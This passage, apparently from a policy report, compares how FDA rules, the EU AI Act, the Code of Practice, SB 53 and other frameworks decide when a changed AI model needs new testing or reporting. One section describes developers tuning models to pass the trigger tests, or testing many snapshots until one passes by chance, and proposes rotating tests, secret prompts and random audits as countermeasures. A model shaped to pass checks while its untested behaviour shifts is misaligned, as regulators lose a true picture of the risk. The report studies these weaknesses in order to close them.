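| FDA, for a medical device with a change plan | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and the plan doesn't cover it | Same | No new application if it follows the plan and passes the agreed tests |
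| EU, for a high-risk system | New assessment if it may affect compliance or changes the purpose, unless planned and assessed in advance | Same | Same |
| EU compute threshold, for another company's changes | Never reached | Almost never reached | Reached only above a third of the original computation |
| Code of Practice, for a signatory's own model | Updated report if the change materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Same | Same; further training is one of the Code's examples |
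| SB 53 | Probably no new report | Depends on the developer's definition | Depends on the developer's definition |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Covered if it significantly changes how OpenAI offers the model and makes an earlier report inapplicable | Same | Covered if the model becomes unexpectedly capable |
| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | Always logged; more if tests show a shift | Action only if tests show a shift | Action only if tests show a shift |

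A new system prompt is the most common of these changes, and existing rules handle it least clearly. An instruction to give shorter answers might be trivial in a travel app but could cause a medical service to leave out a warning. A rule based on effects can distinguish the two cases only after someone has tested for those effects. Under the component trigger, Anthropic would have had to log its April 2026 prompt change, which limited the length of Claude's answers. A capability trigger might not have applied, because the first internal tests found no harm.

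Abraham and Bucknall's proposal leaves a gap for quantization. They classify quantization as a change to the model, but their component trigger covers only the parts around the model. A developer that quantized its model and found no shift on the chosen tests would not have to tell anyone, even if other tests would have shown one. Tests of refusals alone, for example, would have missed the loss of general knowledge in Ferrara's most compressed model. Adding the weights and their numerical precision to the list of components would close the gap with little extra work, because a developer always knows when it has replaced the weights file.

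If a volunteer quantizes an open-weight model, almost none of these rules apply. Quantizing uses too little computation to reach the EU threshold, and SB 53 puts its duties on the company that trained the model. The AI Act could still apply to a business that builds a high-risk system from the quantized file, because it would have to assess the whole system. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work.

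The rules are most consistent about the month of training. Most require new tests or a new report if the model changes enough, but they differ on who decides whether it has. The FDA agrees to the tests and pass marks beforehand, so a maker that gets a bad result can't decide afterwards that the difference is immaterial. Under the Code of Practice and SB 53, the developer makes the initial judgement after it has paid for the training and when it wants to release the model.

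### Tuning a model to the trigger tests

Fixed tests would remove some of that discretion, but developers could learn to pass them, an objection Abraham and Bucknall raise themselves. Once a score has legal consequences, a developer may adjust its model to keep the score within the limit, while the model's behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure.

This can happen without bad faith. Suppose a new snapshot refuses too few of the harmful prompts in the official test set. The engineers add training examples that resemble those prompts, and the score recovers. They may have improved the model's judgement in general or only its answers to prompts of that kind, and the new score doesn't show which. Anthropic faced this problem when it trained Claude Opus 4 on prompts from a published experiment, and it then stopped relying on related tests.

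A developer can also pass by luck if it tests enough snapshots. Suppose ten snapshots have changed enough to require a new test, but random error gives each a 20% chance of scoring within the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A rule could counter this by requiring the developer to report every snapshot it tested and to confirm the chosen snapshot's score on new prompts.

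Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use tests that the developer has not seen. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If the prompts change, new scores are not comparable with old ones, so the developer has to keep the earlier snapshot and run it on the new prompts. If an outsider sends secret prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so the outsider would need a steady supply of new prompts or a copy of the model to test elsewhere.

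The component trigger is much harder to defeat by training, since it depends on whether the developer made a change, not on a score. A developer could still leave a change out of the log, and inspections would have to catch that. A regulator could also require full evaluations of randomly chosen logged changes. If it chose 5% of them, a developer that released ten harmful changes would have a 40% chance of facing a full evaluation of at least one.
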